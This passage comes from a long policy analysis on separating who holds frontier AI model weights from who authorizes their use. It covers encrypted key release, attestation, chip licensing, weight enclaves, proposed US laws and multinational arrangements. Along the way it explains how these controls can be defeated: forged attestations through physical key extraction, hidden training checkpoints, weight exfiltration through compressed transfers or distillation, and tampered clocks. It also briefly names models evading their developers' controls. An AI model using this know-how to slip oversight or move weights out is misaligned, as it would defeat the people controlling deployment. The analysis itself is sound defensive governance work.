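Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. According to elsiejang1's summary, RAND says the protected environment should generate the key and be the only place that stores it. A threshold version would have to relax the storage requirement. The protected software could generate the key, encrypt the weights, send out the five shares and then erase the original key.

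### Making the permission run out

The standard procedure gives the authorizer little ability to stop the model from being used after the first approval. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". A machine that received its key in January could still be running the model in December, even if the authorizer had since withdrawn approval. A restart would require a new key release, but the custodian can avoid restarting.

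One solution is to put the expiry into the approved package. The software could erase the weights and stop unless a new signed permission arrived every day. The custodian could not remove this rule without changing the fingerprint. The custodian might be able to set back the machine's clock, though, so a safer rule would have the software count its output and stop after, say, ten million tokens.

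*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, describes a demonstration in which a model's owner could lease it to an untrusted borrower. The borrower ran the model on its own machine, while the owner received reliable reports of how much computing was done and had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, which are too slow for a large model, and its makers warned that some hardware attacks still had to be addressed.

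If Claude had run on an expiring key that Anthropic renewed daily, Anthropic would have had the power over deployed copies that the Pentagon, in their dispute, accused it of wanting. A military customer would probably refuse such terms, and might accept them only if the renewal periods were long or a public body controlled the renewals.

### Which chips can do it, and at what cost

Protected memory on ordinary processors is about twenty years old, but large models run mostly on separate AI chips, and until recently the weights lost their protection when they moved to those chips. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing, a feature that became available in July 2023. By late 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company supported it on three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). The Rubin platform was in full production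 by then.

Other chipmakers were behind. Early in 2026, elsiejang1 found no equivalent protection on Google's TPUs or on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. AMD's chips had to rely on the protection of the main processor beside them. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs had described that arrangement as a fallback that might leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a chip for "secure and confidential inference", the TPU 8tx, as coming soon. AMD (2026) advertises "advanced security" for its new MI400 series, which is too vague to show whether those chips have equivalent protection of their own.

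This unevenness makes it difficult for an authorizer to require that weights be readable only in protected memory. Anthropic trains and serves its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and such a rule would exclude much of the hardware it uses.

Model size has been another limit. NVIDIA's eight-chip Blackwell machines encrypt the links between their chips, so a model can run across all eight. Eight B200 chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory (about 183 gigabytes each), slightly too little for Kimi K3. The Rubin generation extends the protection to a rack of 72 chips.

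Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on one eight-chip B200 machine with and without this protection in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With good settings, protection reduced a large model's output by about 1% to 3%. With the serving software's default settings, the loss could reach 30% to 40%.

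Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the instructions that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Each takes about 12 microseconds longer because the machine encrypts the channel between them. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the instructions into one package, each step took only 4% longer.

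Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small loss of output, but NVIDIA's own test on a newer machine found a somewhat larger loss, between 1% and 7.5%. Neither test measured how strong the protection is.

### What physical access changes

The commercial products are designed to protect against an attacker who controls all the software on a machine, but not one who also tampers with the hardware, and a custodian can do both.

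The weights are probably unencrypted while they are in the AI chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says they are stored there as plain numbers, behind controls on which programs may read them, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. elsiejang1 reports the same about the H100, though Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the chip's memory. The access controls can stop an administrator's software but offer less protection against somebody who opens the case.

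In 2025 a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that the danger was practical. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. The keys included some that sign attestations, and NVIDIA's protection depends on the main processor's attestation as well as its own. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from the threats it protects against.

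A forged attestation does more damage than a leak from one machine. The key holders would receive a report with a valid signature, find that it matched their policy, and send the key to a computer with no protection. Requiring approval from three of five key holders would not help, since the same forgery would deceive all of them. The custodian would permanently have a readable copy of the weights, and the key holders could not stop its use by refusing later requests.

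Still, the custodian would need to tamper with a server without anyone noticing. An authorizer can make that harder with cameras, seals on the racks and unannounced inspections. These measures would probably be enough against a few dishonest employees at a cloud company whose managers want to prevent theft. They are much weaker against a government custodian that controls the building and the guards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. RAND wants hardware to have built-in protection against physical attack before anyone relies on it for the most valuable weights, and noted in 2024 that the H100 lacked this protection.

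Attestation also shows which software is running but not whether it is secure. Approved software could have a flaw that exposes the weights and still match its approved fingerprint. RAND therefore asks for audited code that can output only the model's answers. Auditing takes time, and every update changes the fingerprint, so a developer that updated its serving software weekly would need 52 approvals a year.

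### The developer's own copy

Key release can restrain a host or customer who has received only encrypted weights. It does little to restrain the developer, who made the weights and had readable copies throughout training. The developer could encrypt one copy, give the key to an authorizer and promise to delete the rest, but nobody could confirm the deletion. UK Biobank had the same problem with institutions that had downloaded its data.

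Model locking is a proposal to close this gap by encrypting the weights from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, describes how it would work. A secure processor would sit between each AI chip and the rest of the computer and encrypt any piece of the weights that left the chip. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips. To run it anywhere else, they would need a key from an outside body, which might be a regulator, a treaty organization or several parties who had to agree.

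No such chips are on sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years of research and say the chips would have to change. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the underlying hardware, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a supervising processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

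Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves raise the more serious objection, that locking would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally. Researchers test a model by sending it requests and reading the answers, and misuse involves the same steps, so a lock that permits unlimited testing also permits unlimited internal deployment. The supervising processor could instead allow a fixed amount of output for testing and require approval for more. This would not prevent small-scale misuse, but it could stop a developer from secretly running thousands of copies of an unapproved model.

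A developer could try a rougher version now by training inside confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight Blackwell chips, nearly all of it from encrypting traffic between the chips. A frontier model needs thousands of chips in many machines, and they did not measure transfers between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. On a training run that costs $1 billion, even a 10% slowdown would add about $100 million. Few developers would accept that without a legal duty or a strong fear of theft.

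### Chips that need a license

A license for the chip would work even if the custodian had a readable copy of the weights. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operations it controls do not work. The block produces a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until another license arrives. The authorizer can therefore turn the chip off by no longer issuing licenses, without having to find it or send it a signal.

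The large number of blocks is the main defense against tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks contain no secret worth extracting, because they only check signatures and the authorizer keeps the signing key. Petrie suggests dividing control of that key among several independent parties. The blocks take up little of the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

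The bigger drawback is that a new chip takes years to design and manufacture. Replacing the chips already in use would take longer, and until then they would go on running any model without a license. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a weaker form of licensing could reach existing chips within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software built into a device. They rate this version's resistance to tampering as low.

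Licensing in Petrie's main design also cannot target a single model, because a license lets a chip run any computation. To stop one dangerous model, an authorizer would have to stop the hospital software and weather forecasts on the same chips too. Until future work produces licenses for particular weights, whoever controls the signing key has power over whole data centers, not just one model, and countries that buy the chips would have good reason to fear that. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all the licensed chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Petrie also recommends licenses that last for days, in case a network fails.

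### Calculating with weights that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. A custodian could run a whole model this way without decrypting the weights. Each answer would be unreadable until the key holders decrypted it, so they could veto any of them.

Secure multi-party computation divides the weights themselves. Suppose one weight is 7. A dealer splits it into two random-looking parts, 19 and −12, and gives one to each of two companies. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the first company computes 19 × 3 = 57 and the second computes −12 × 3 = −36. The results add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, though neither company knew the weight. Real systems use modular arithmetic, as Shamir's scheme does, so that one part alone reveals nothing about the weight.

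The companies have to keep the intermediate results in parts as well, because if they added them up after each step, anyone who knew that the input was 3 and the result 21 could work out the weight. They must then exchange messages whenever they multiply two numbers that are both split into parts, or apply a step other than addition and multiplication. A large model needs an enormous number of these messages.

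PUMA, a three-server system published in 2023, was roughly 10,000 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor. It took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, which a graphics processor does in a few hundredths of a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Newer systems are faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would only cut that to 15 minutes, and Kimi K3 is a far larger model. Homomorphic encryption usually needs even more computing.

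Multi-party computation would be very well suited to separating custody from deployment authority if it were fast enough, because it doesn't rely on a chipmaker's secrets or on keeping the custodian away from the hardware. It still requires that the companies not combine their shares of the weights and that the dealer delete the original copy. For now, it might be practical for a few valuable queries to a small model, but not for everyday use of a frontier model.

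### Weight enclaves and slow exits

If the custodian must have readable weights, an authorizer can still try to keep them in one building. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out how to do this. SL5, or Security Level 5, is RAND's term for security that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The task force behind the draft, which includes security engineers from frontier developers, wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

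The design centers on the "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. Every system that needs direct access to the weights runs inside it, and the enclave runs only software that has passed tests and carries an approved signature. Electromagnetic shielding surrounds the racks, and two people must approve critical operations. The wider network around the enclave is not connected to the internet.

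Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Software cannot raise the limit, so it holds even if intruders take over every computer inside undetected. Anything too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The arithmetic shows why this works. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each is 8 trillion bits:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Calculation | Time for the weights to leave |
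|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds | About 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds | About 93 days |

At one megabit (125,000 bytes) a second, the slower connection could still carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, assuming roughly four bytes per token. That is plenty for a laboratory's researchers, but not for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. The draft leaves each organization to set its own limit based on the size of its model and the threats it expects. It also suggests ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out.

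A thief could cut the 93 days to about 46 by compressing the weights to four bits each. Distillation would let a rival train on the model's answers without copying the weights at all, and the same connection could carry 250 billion tokens of those answers in 93 days. The draft counts outputs among the things to protect, but a speed limit applies equally to the answers a researcher needs and those a thief is collecting.

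For separation, the larger weakness is that the developer would run the enclave, and its own chief security officer or site manager would certify the facility. The draft is mainly intended for a developer whose models do much of its AI research, and who therefore gains most from a model by using it internally. An enclave would let that developer use the model as much as it liked. If an authorizer took charge of the speed limiter and the physical media, it could control copying of the weights but not whether the developer runs the model.

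The draft also calls for chips that protect their memory from the rest of the computer, resist physical tampering and run only authorized code. It notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the main processor for part of this. Buyers have to ask for such features years before a chip exists, since manufacturers cannot add them afterwards.

### What an authorizer can enforce, and what it cannot see

An authorizer could enforce a veto today against a cloud company or a customer if the host receives only encrypted weights and runs them on recent NVIDIA chips, the approved software requires regular renewal of its authorization, and somebody other than the host watches the machines. An administrator who tried to run the model without permission would then fail, which no contract can guarantee. Against a determined state with the machines in its own building, the same arrangement would mostly delay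 unauthorized use.

An authorizer that wants a veto over the developer needs hardware that nobody yet sells, either chips that lock the weights during training or chips that stop working without a license. Until such chips are available, the authorizer can restrain a developer only by placing people and equipment inside its data centers.

Even perfect hardware would not check what a model is used for. Suppose an authorizer approves a model for answering a telephone company's customers, and the company uses it to search their calls for political opinions. The weights, software and chips are all the approved ones, so the attestation is correct, and the key holders release the key before any misuse has happened. Observing the chips afterwards would not reveal much either. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an operator is trying to hide a chip's work, it will be difficult to tell even what kind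 of work it is from outside signs such as power consumption.

The authorizer can require the approved package to include a filter that refuses certain requests. Attestation would then prove that the filter was running, which is more than Anthropic could prove about Claude on the Pentagon's networks. It would not prove that the filter recognized forbidden requests worded to look innocent.

Reading the requests would help the authorizer more, but confidential computing is also designed to prevent that. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the customer's inputs nor the model's outputs, and the records of key releases don't include them. The package could instead keep encrypted logs that only the authorizer could open, but a hospital or a defense ministry would then have to let an outsider read its requests.

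## Who could be the custodian, and who could authorize deployment?

Key release can lock a host out of a model whether the key belongs to the developer's own safety staff, a trustee, a government agency or a group of allied countries. The hardware would work just as well if the authorizer were badly chosen.

The table compares five designs. The government and multinational designs are close to published proposals. The other three are extrapolated from how companies, trusts and escrow services already work. Giving the authorizer a decryption key is an extrapolation in all five, because the published proposals rely mainly on legal orders.

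| Design | Who holds the weights | Who approves a use | Who can order a use | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units inside one developer | Security unit | Safety unit | Chief executive | Internal auditors who report to the board |
| Developer with an independent trustee | Developer | Developer and trustee together | Nobody alone | A firm the trustee hires |
| Neutral company or cloud host | The host | Developer and an outside key holder | Nobody alone | A security firm independent of both |
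| Private custodian, government authorizer | Developer or host | Public agency, when the developer applies | Nobody, unless another law allows it | Government examiners or licensed private firms |
| Multinational body | A central project and licensed national hosts | Member governments | The leading government, in the fullest proposal | An international agency |

### Separate units inside the developer

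OpenAI's Control Room shows how a developer could start by splitting custody and authority between two internal units. One would run the machines and hold the encrypted weights. The other would control the key, and its head would answer to the board's safety committee, which alone could dismiss them. The two units could settle a routine request in minutes, so this design would slow useful deployment less than any other. It would also add no new institution that might grow too powerful.

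Separate units within the developer would restrain a dishonest engineer or an impatient product manager, but probably not a determined chief executive, who sets both units' budgets and promotions. Developers also interpret their own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites an allegation that OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached OpenAI's own "high" risk level for cybersecurity, without some safeguards that critics thought this level required. ARI concludes that decisions about dangerous models "should not rest on a developer's unilateral judgment". Separate units are still worth having under every other design, because an outside authorizer cannot watch each engineer.

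### A trustee with part of the key

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee are partly independent of the companies they oversee, but they rely on those companies' staff to carry out their decisions. If such a body held one of two parts of the key and had to renew its permission to run the model every week, machines that enforced the expiry would stop the model when the permission ran out, even if the staff wanted to keep running it.

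Part-time trustees cannot judge a frontier model from a slide presentation. They would need their own testers, and an officer on call who could decide routine requests between meetings. Without this staff, the trustees would either delay useful releases or approve whatever the developer sent.

This design would also let a handful of private people decide what hundreds of millions of customers may use. The danger is limited because the trustee would hold only a veto and could not run the model or sell access to it. The founding document could limit it further by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring published reasons and letting a court remove a trustee who ignored these rules. It would also have to prevent shareholders from removing the veto by amendment. Even in a well-designed arrangement, the trustee would normally be in the developer's country, so one government could pressure both.

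### A neutral host

Cloud companies already have the machines to store and run a frontier model, but the largest of them are not neutral. Google sells its own models, Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. A host that charges per token also earns more when the authorizer approves a deployment.

A neutral custodian would have no model of its own and no shares in the developer, and its fee would not depend on approvals. Such a company could cheaply store an encrypted backup in a vault, but that would not give it control over the copies in daily use. It would have to operate the data center that serves customers, which is a far larger business. A possible compromise is to leave the machines with a cloud company and pay a smaller firm to run the cameras, seals and attestation checks.

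The host could delay deployment by refusing to start a machine, so its contract should let it refuse only for listed reasons, such as a failed attestation. The greater danger is that several developers choose the same host, because a single break-in or government order could then affect all of them. Using several hosts would reduce that dependence. If each host had only encrypted weights, adding hosts would also be much safer than in ordinary cloud hosting, because none of them could run a model alone.

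### A government authorizer

Most American proposals in 2026 would give a public body authority over models without giving it custody. By December three serious bills were before Congress or close to it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bills share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish an evaluation system and the government could block dangerous models.

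The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures 18 months later.

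Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest toward formal licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. The bill relies on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors. Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

The FRONTIER Act also uses private auditors but sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the July version would require an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that nobody would have to decide, before a model reached the public, whether to block it.

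Other proposals would put authority elsewhere:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would keep an advanced model off the market until it met safety criteria in a program run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).
- A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports.
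- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would embed federal examiners with full access to facilities and models, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. Federal agencies would also publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own safeguards.

Embedded examiners come closest to giving an authorizer its own view of internal deployment. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition also asks for mandatory independent audits before a company uses a model internally. "Full access" should be limited, however, so that examiners can test the model on the developer's machines but cannot take a copy.

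All these powers rely on the company's own staff to carry out an order. To enforce the veto technically, Congress would also have to give the agency part of the decryption key. That would matter most for internal use, where outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had obeyed the order.

Anthropic circulated a much narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous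 release than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

Thresholds like these protect developers from arbitrary orders, which is a fair aim after the June suspension. But "imminent" is a poor test for approving a release, because the harm from a model that is still private usually depends on what somebody does with it months later. A high threshold makes more sense for recalling a model that people already depend on than for approving a new one.

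#### Would it be too slow or too political?

Sexton points out that frontier models appear every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. The government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a $15 million budget, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing. Private auditors might work faster, but they would have more trouble getting classified information about threats.

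More money would not solve the whole problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favors private auditors, likewise says that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. An approval would therefore rest on an informed guess. That is a good reason to make approvals temporary and begin with few users, but it does little to justify leaving the decision to the company that profits from deployment.

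A government authorizer could also punish critics or favor friends. Sexton notes that the Trump administration never explained why it lifted the controls on Fable 5 or what had made the model safe. He also argues that the White House already has a standing veto in practice. If so, a statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals could reduce the government's arbitrary power, but one that merely added a licensing requirement to the existing powers would increase it.

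### A multinational authorizer

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal for dividing the roles among countries. Governments and companies from the United States and allied democracies would jointly pay for a large computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models there. American security agencies would protect the cluster.

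Belfield offers two ways to share a finished model. The project could keep the weights and let users in member countries use the model over a network, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. A licensed host could fine-tune the model and serve local customers. An international agency would monitor the hosts to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning, much as inspectors track uranium from an enrichment plant to power stations.

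The licensed hosts would have custody without full authority, but the United States would have both. The original weights would be on its soil, guarded by its own agencies. Belfield thinks the US government would probably be the main decision-maker, because voting by consensus or majority would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could state their views and withdraw, but the United States would have the final say. The arrangement would restrain the allies much more than it would restrain the United States.

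In a section on chips, Belfield describes a better tool, hardware that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so each party would have a veto. Using this for deployment as well would go beyond what Belfield describes, but it would give the allies real authority.

A veto for every country could block nearly everything, so a threshold of approvals would work better. Suppose five countries judge requests independently, and each approves 90% of good uses in time and 5% of bad ones.

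| Approvals needed | Good uses approved | Bad uses approved |
|---|---|---|
| One authorizer, acting alone | 90% | 5% |
| All five | 59% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.12% |

Requiring approval from three of five countries is better than having a single authorizer on both counts, but this depends on the countries making their own judgments. Belfield notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defense against China. If three of the five members normally followed the United States, the threshold would add little.

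*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explores a related arrangement based on the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had. The United States could therefore block these decisions but could not make them alone. A similar rule might persuade a leading country to join without giving it sole authority over the AI model.

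Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why that limit matters. A leader who wants to seize power has normally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could replace those people, a few leaders with exclusive control of the systems would need far less help. The paper recommends sharing access to powerful AI among several independent parties and checking models for hidden loyalties. Shared access lets rivals counter one another, but it doesn't stop one of them from acting first, as requiring joint approval would. Joint approval for the most dangerous uses is an inference from the paper's reasoning, and it would work best alongside wide access for ordinary uses.

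Belfield acknowledges that the allied project could reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to one. In Belfield's judgment, an allied project would be safer and more legitimate than a private or national one, but less feasible than either. The safety ranking assumes that several governments would question each other's decisions, so a project that lets one government decide gives up much of that advantage.

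### One model, from training to retirement

This hypothetical arrangement combines a neutral host with a government authorizer. The host holds the encrypted weights. The developer holds one part of the key and a public agency holds the other, and each keeps a backup of its part. The host's machines need both parts to start the model, and permission lasts a week at a time. The agency must agree before the developer can deploy the model, but it cannot order the model's use.

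| Stage | Whose approval is needed | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Nobody's, but the developer must notify the agency | Same day |
| Sealing the weights | Developer and agency both sign the record | 24 hours |
| Testing | Both, in advance, for named testers and a fixed amount of output | No wait, and tests last up to 30 days |
| Staff use | Both | Within 14 days of the test results |
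| Limited release | Both, for named customers and purposes | 7 days |
| Public release | Both | 30 days after the limited release begins |
| Urgent patch | Developer and the agency's duty officer | 4 hours, with a full review within 7 days |
| Fine-tuned variant | Nobody's within limits set in advance, otherwise both | Minutes for automatic tests, otherwise 7 days |
| Recall | Developer, agency or host, each acting alone | Immediately, for up to 72 hours unless a review panel extends it |
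| Retirement | Both | 90 days' notice to customers |

Sealing is the weakest stage. Unless the chips locked the weights during training, the developer has had readable copies all along, and nobody can prove that it erased every one. Inspectors would have to log the copies from the start of training and watch the developer erase them.

If every stage took the longest time allowed, public release would come 82 days after the end of training (1 + 30 + 14 + 7 + 30). That is a serious delay when competitors release models every few months. The agency could shorten it by testing intermediate versions during training, so that the final tests covered only what had changed. The delay would also be shorter for hospitals, software maintainers and other selected customers, who would be using the model during the 30 days of limited release. Sexton recommends tiered releases for this reason, with the defenders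 of critical infrastructure getting access first.

The rules must also specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Under automatic approval, a dangerous model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to review it in time, while automatic refusal would let a hostile agency block a model without giving a reason. For a release, refusal is the safer default, provided the developer can challenge the delay before a court or review panel within days. Automatic approval makes more sense for a patch that only tightens safeguards.

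Developers would probably object most to waiting for permission to let their own staff use the model. Many of the benefits of a frontier model come from internal research, and every day of delay helps competitors. But exempting staff would let a developer run thousands of copies for any purpose and label the work research. The agency could broadly approve ordinary coding and analysis but require a separate application before the model trains its successor or works without supervision.

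#### Changes after release

Suppose an attacker finds a way around the model's safeguards on a Saturday night. The developer can fix the filter in an hour, but the fix changes the software's fingerprint, so the host's machines will reject it until the agency adds the new fingerprint to its policy. A slow authorizer would prolong the danger. The duty officer only needs to check that the patch comes from the developer, tightens the filter and changes nothing else. If that check fails, the developer can suspend the affected feature until Monday.

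Thousands of customers may want to fine-tune the model, too many for the agency to review each variant, so it would approve the fine-tuning service, its banned subjects and its automatic tests. A hospital that trained a variant on discharge letters could use it minutes after it passed the tests. A variant that showed new skill at writing malicious software would wait for both approvals. The host would keep every variant encrypted, as it does the original, because a customer who downloaded one would have a readable copy of most of the model.

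Any one party can recall the model because a wrong stop is usually easier to reverse than a wrong release. But stopping a model can hurt people, for example if an emergency service depends on it. The 72-hour limit therefore prevents one party from making a precautionary stop permanent. To extend the stop, that party would have to show evidence to a panel that includes technical experts and a judge. In June 2026, such a rule would have required the government to justify its suspension of Fable 5 on the third day. The government instead lifted the suspension on the eighteenth day without explanation.

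Retiring a model is technically simple, since destroying every copy of either key part makes the encrypted weights useless. It needs both parties' consent, because otherwise the agency could destroy the developer's property by deleting a 32-byte file. The parties should also wait until any lawsuits over the model have ended, because a court may need to have experts examine it. Retirement doesn't affect a stolen unencrypted copy or a rival model trained on the original's answers.

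### Bailment, trust or escrow

A bailment is an arrangement in which an owner hands something over for safekeeping or another limited purpose, as with a coat at a theater cloakroom. The keeper must take care of it and return it. Custody of model weights seems to fit this description, but bailment law developed around physical things. In 2014 England's Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* that a company could not withhold a customer's electronic database over an unpaid bill, because the law did not recognize possession of an intangible thing. A court could more easily find a bailment of a sealed disk than of the weights stored on it.

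An escrow contract is more flexible. In ordinary software escrow, a company deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to a customer if the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The agent follows written conditions and has little discretion. That suits a host or a key-storage firm, which should not be deciding whether a model is safe. The contract can list who may give instructions, how to confirm unusual instructions, and which court decides between rival claimants. But the parties who signed it can usually agree to change it. If the only parties are the developer and a host that wants the developer's business, they could agree to cancel the safeguard.

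A trust can outlast such an agreement. The trustee would own one part of the key and have a legal duty to use it for a stated purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic's trust was established, allows trusts that serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The purpose needs careful wording, because a trustee who had to protect shareholders might have a duty to approve a profitable but dangerous release.

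The most practical arrangement probably combines several of these forms. The developer would keep ownership of the weights and the revenue from them, a trust or public agency would hold part of the key, and an escrow contract would bind the host. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the encrypted weights, but the buyer would still need the authorizer's approval to run them. A statute would have to make it illegal to run an unsealed copy, because a contract wouldn't bind a thief or a future owner who never signed it.

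### Who appoints them, who pays and who is liable

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Sexton warns that the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act could become rubber stamps because the companies they examine would pay them. Anthropic's draft would ban payments that depend on the result of an evaluation. That rule is useful but easy to get around, because a developer unhappy with its evaluation could hire a different auditor the next year.

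A better rule would have all frontier developers pay into a common fund and let the regulator assign the auditors. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year. If five developers shared that equally, each would pay $20 million, or 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The host should receive a fixed fee for the computing capacity it reserves, whether or not the authorizer approves a use. Even without a statute, the White House's AI task force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

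Appointments are harder to insulate from political pressure than budgets. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A president who wanted a particular decision could press the secretary, who could press the director. A commission with several members and staggered terms would be harder to capture, but since 2020 the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. A trustee whom only a court can remove might therefore be more independent than an agency, though it would have less democratic legitimacy. A sensible compromise would let elected officials write the criteria for deployment and leave individual decisions to people they cannot easily dismiss.

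Each party should be liable for its own choices. The host would pay for lost copies and for running a model without permission. The developer would remain responsible for defects and for the accuracy of what it told the authorizer. The SAFE AI Act would go further and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Official approval should not cancel a developer's liability, or developers would have an incentive to tell the agency as little as possible.

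Liability is difficult to set for the authorizer. American law generally protects federal agencies from lawsuits over discretionary decisions, so people harmed by a reckless approval might recover nothing from the agency. A private trustee, by contrast, might refuse every deployment for fear of an enormous claim. Insurance could cover a trustee's honest mistakes, with personal liability only for bad faith. For losses too large for any one company, Congress could copy the system used for nuclear power, in which each operator must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's coverage. Developers would then have a financial interest in how well their competitors guard model weights.

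## How could separation fail for model weights?

Separation could fail even if the authorizer is carefully chosen, the host is properly paid and liability is clear. Somebody might get a model's abilities without going through the custodian, the authorizer's approval might become a formality, or the parties might block uses they should allow.

### Getting around the custodian

#### A copy from before the handover

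The developer could defeat the arrangement most simply by keeping a readable copy of the weights from training, even one saved before training finished. Training software regularly saves the model's current state so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saved every three hours would produce 720 of these checkpoints, and the last few would be almost as capable as the final model. Hiding a checkpoint would take little space, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

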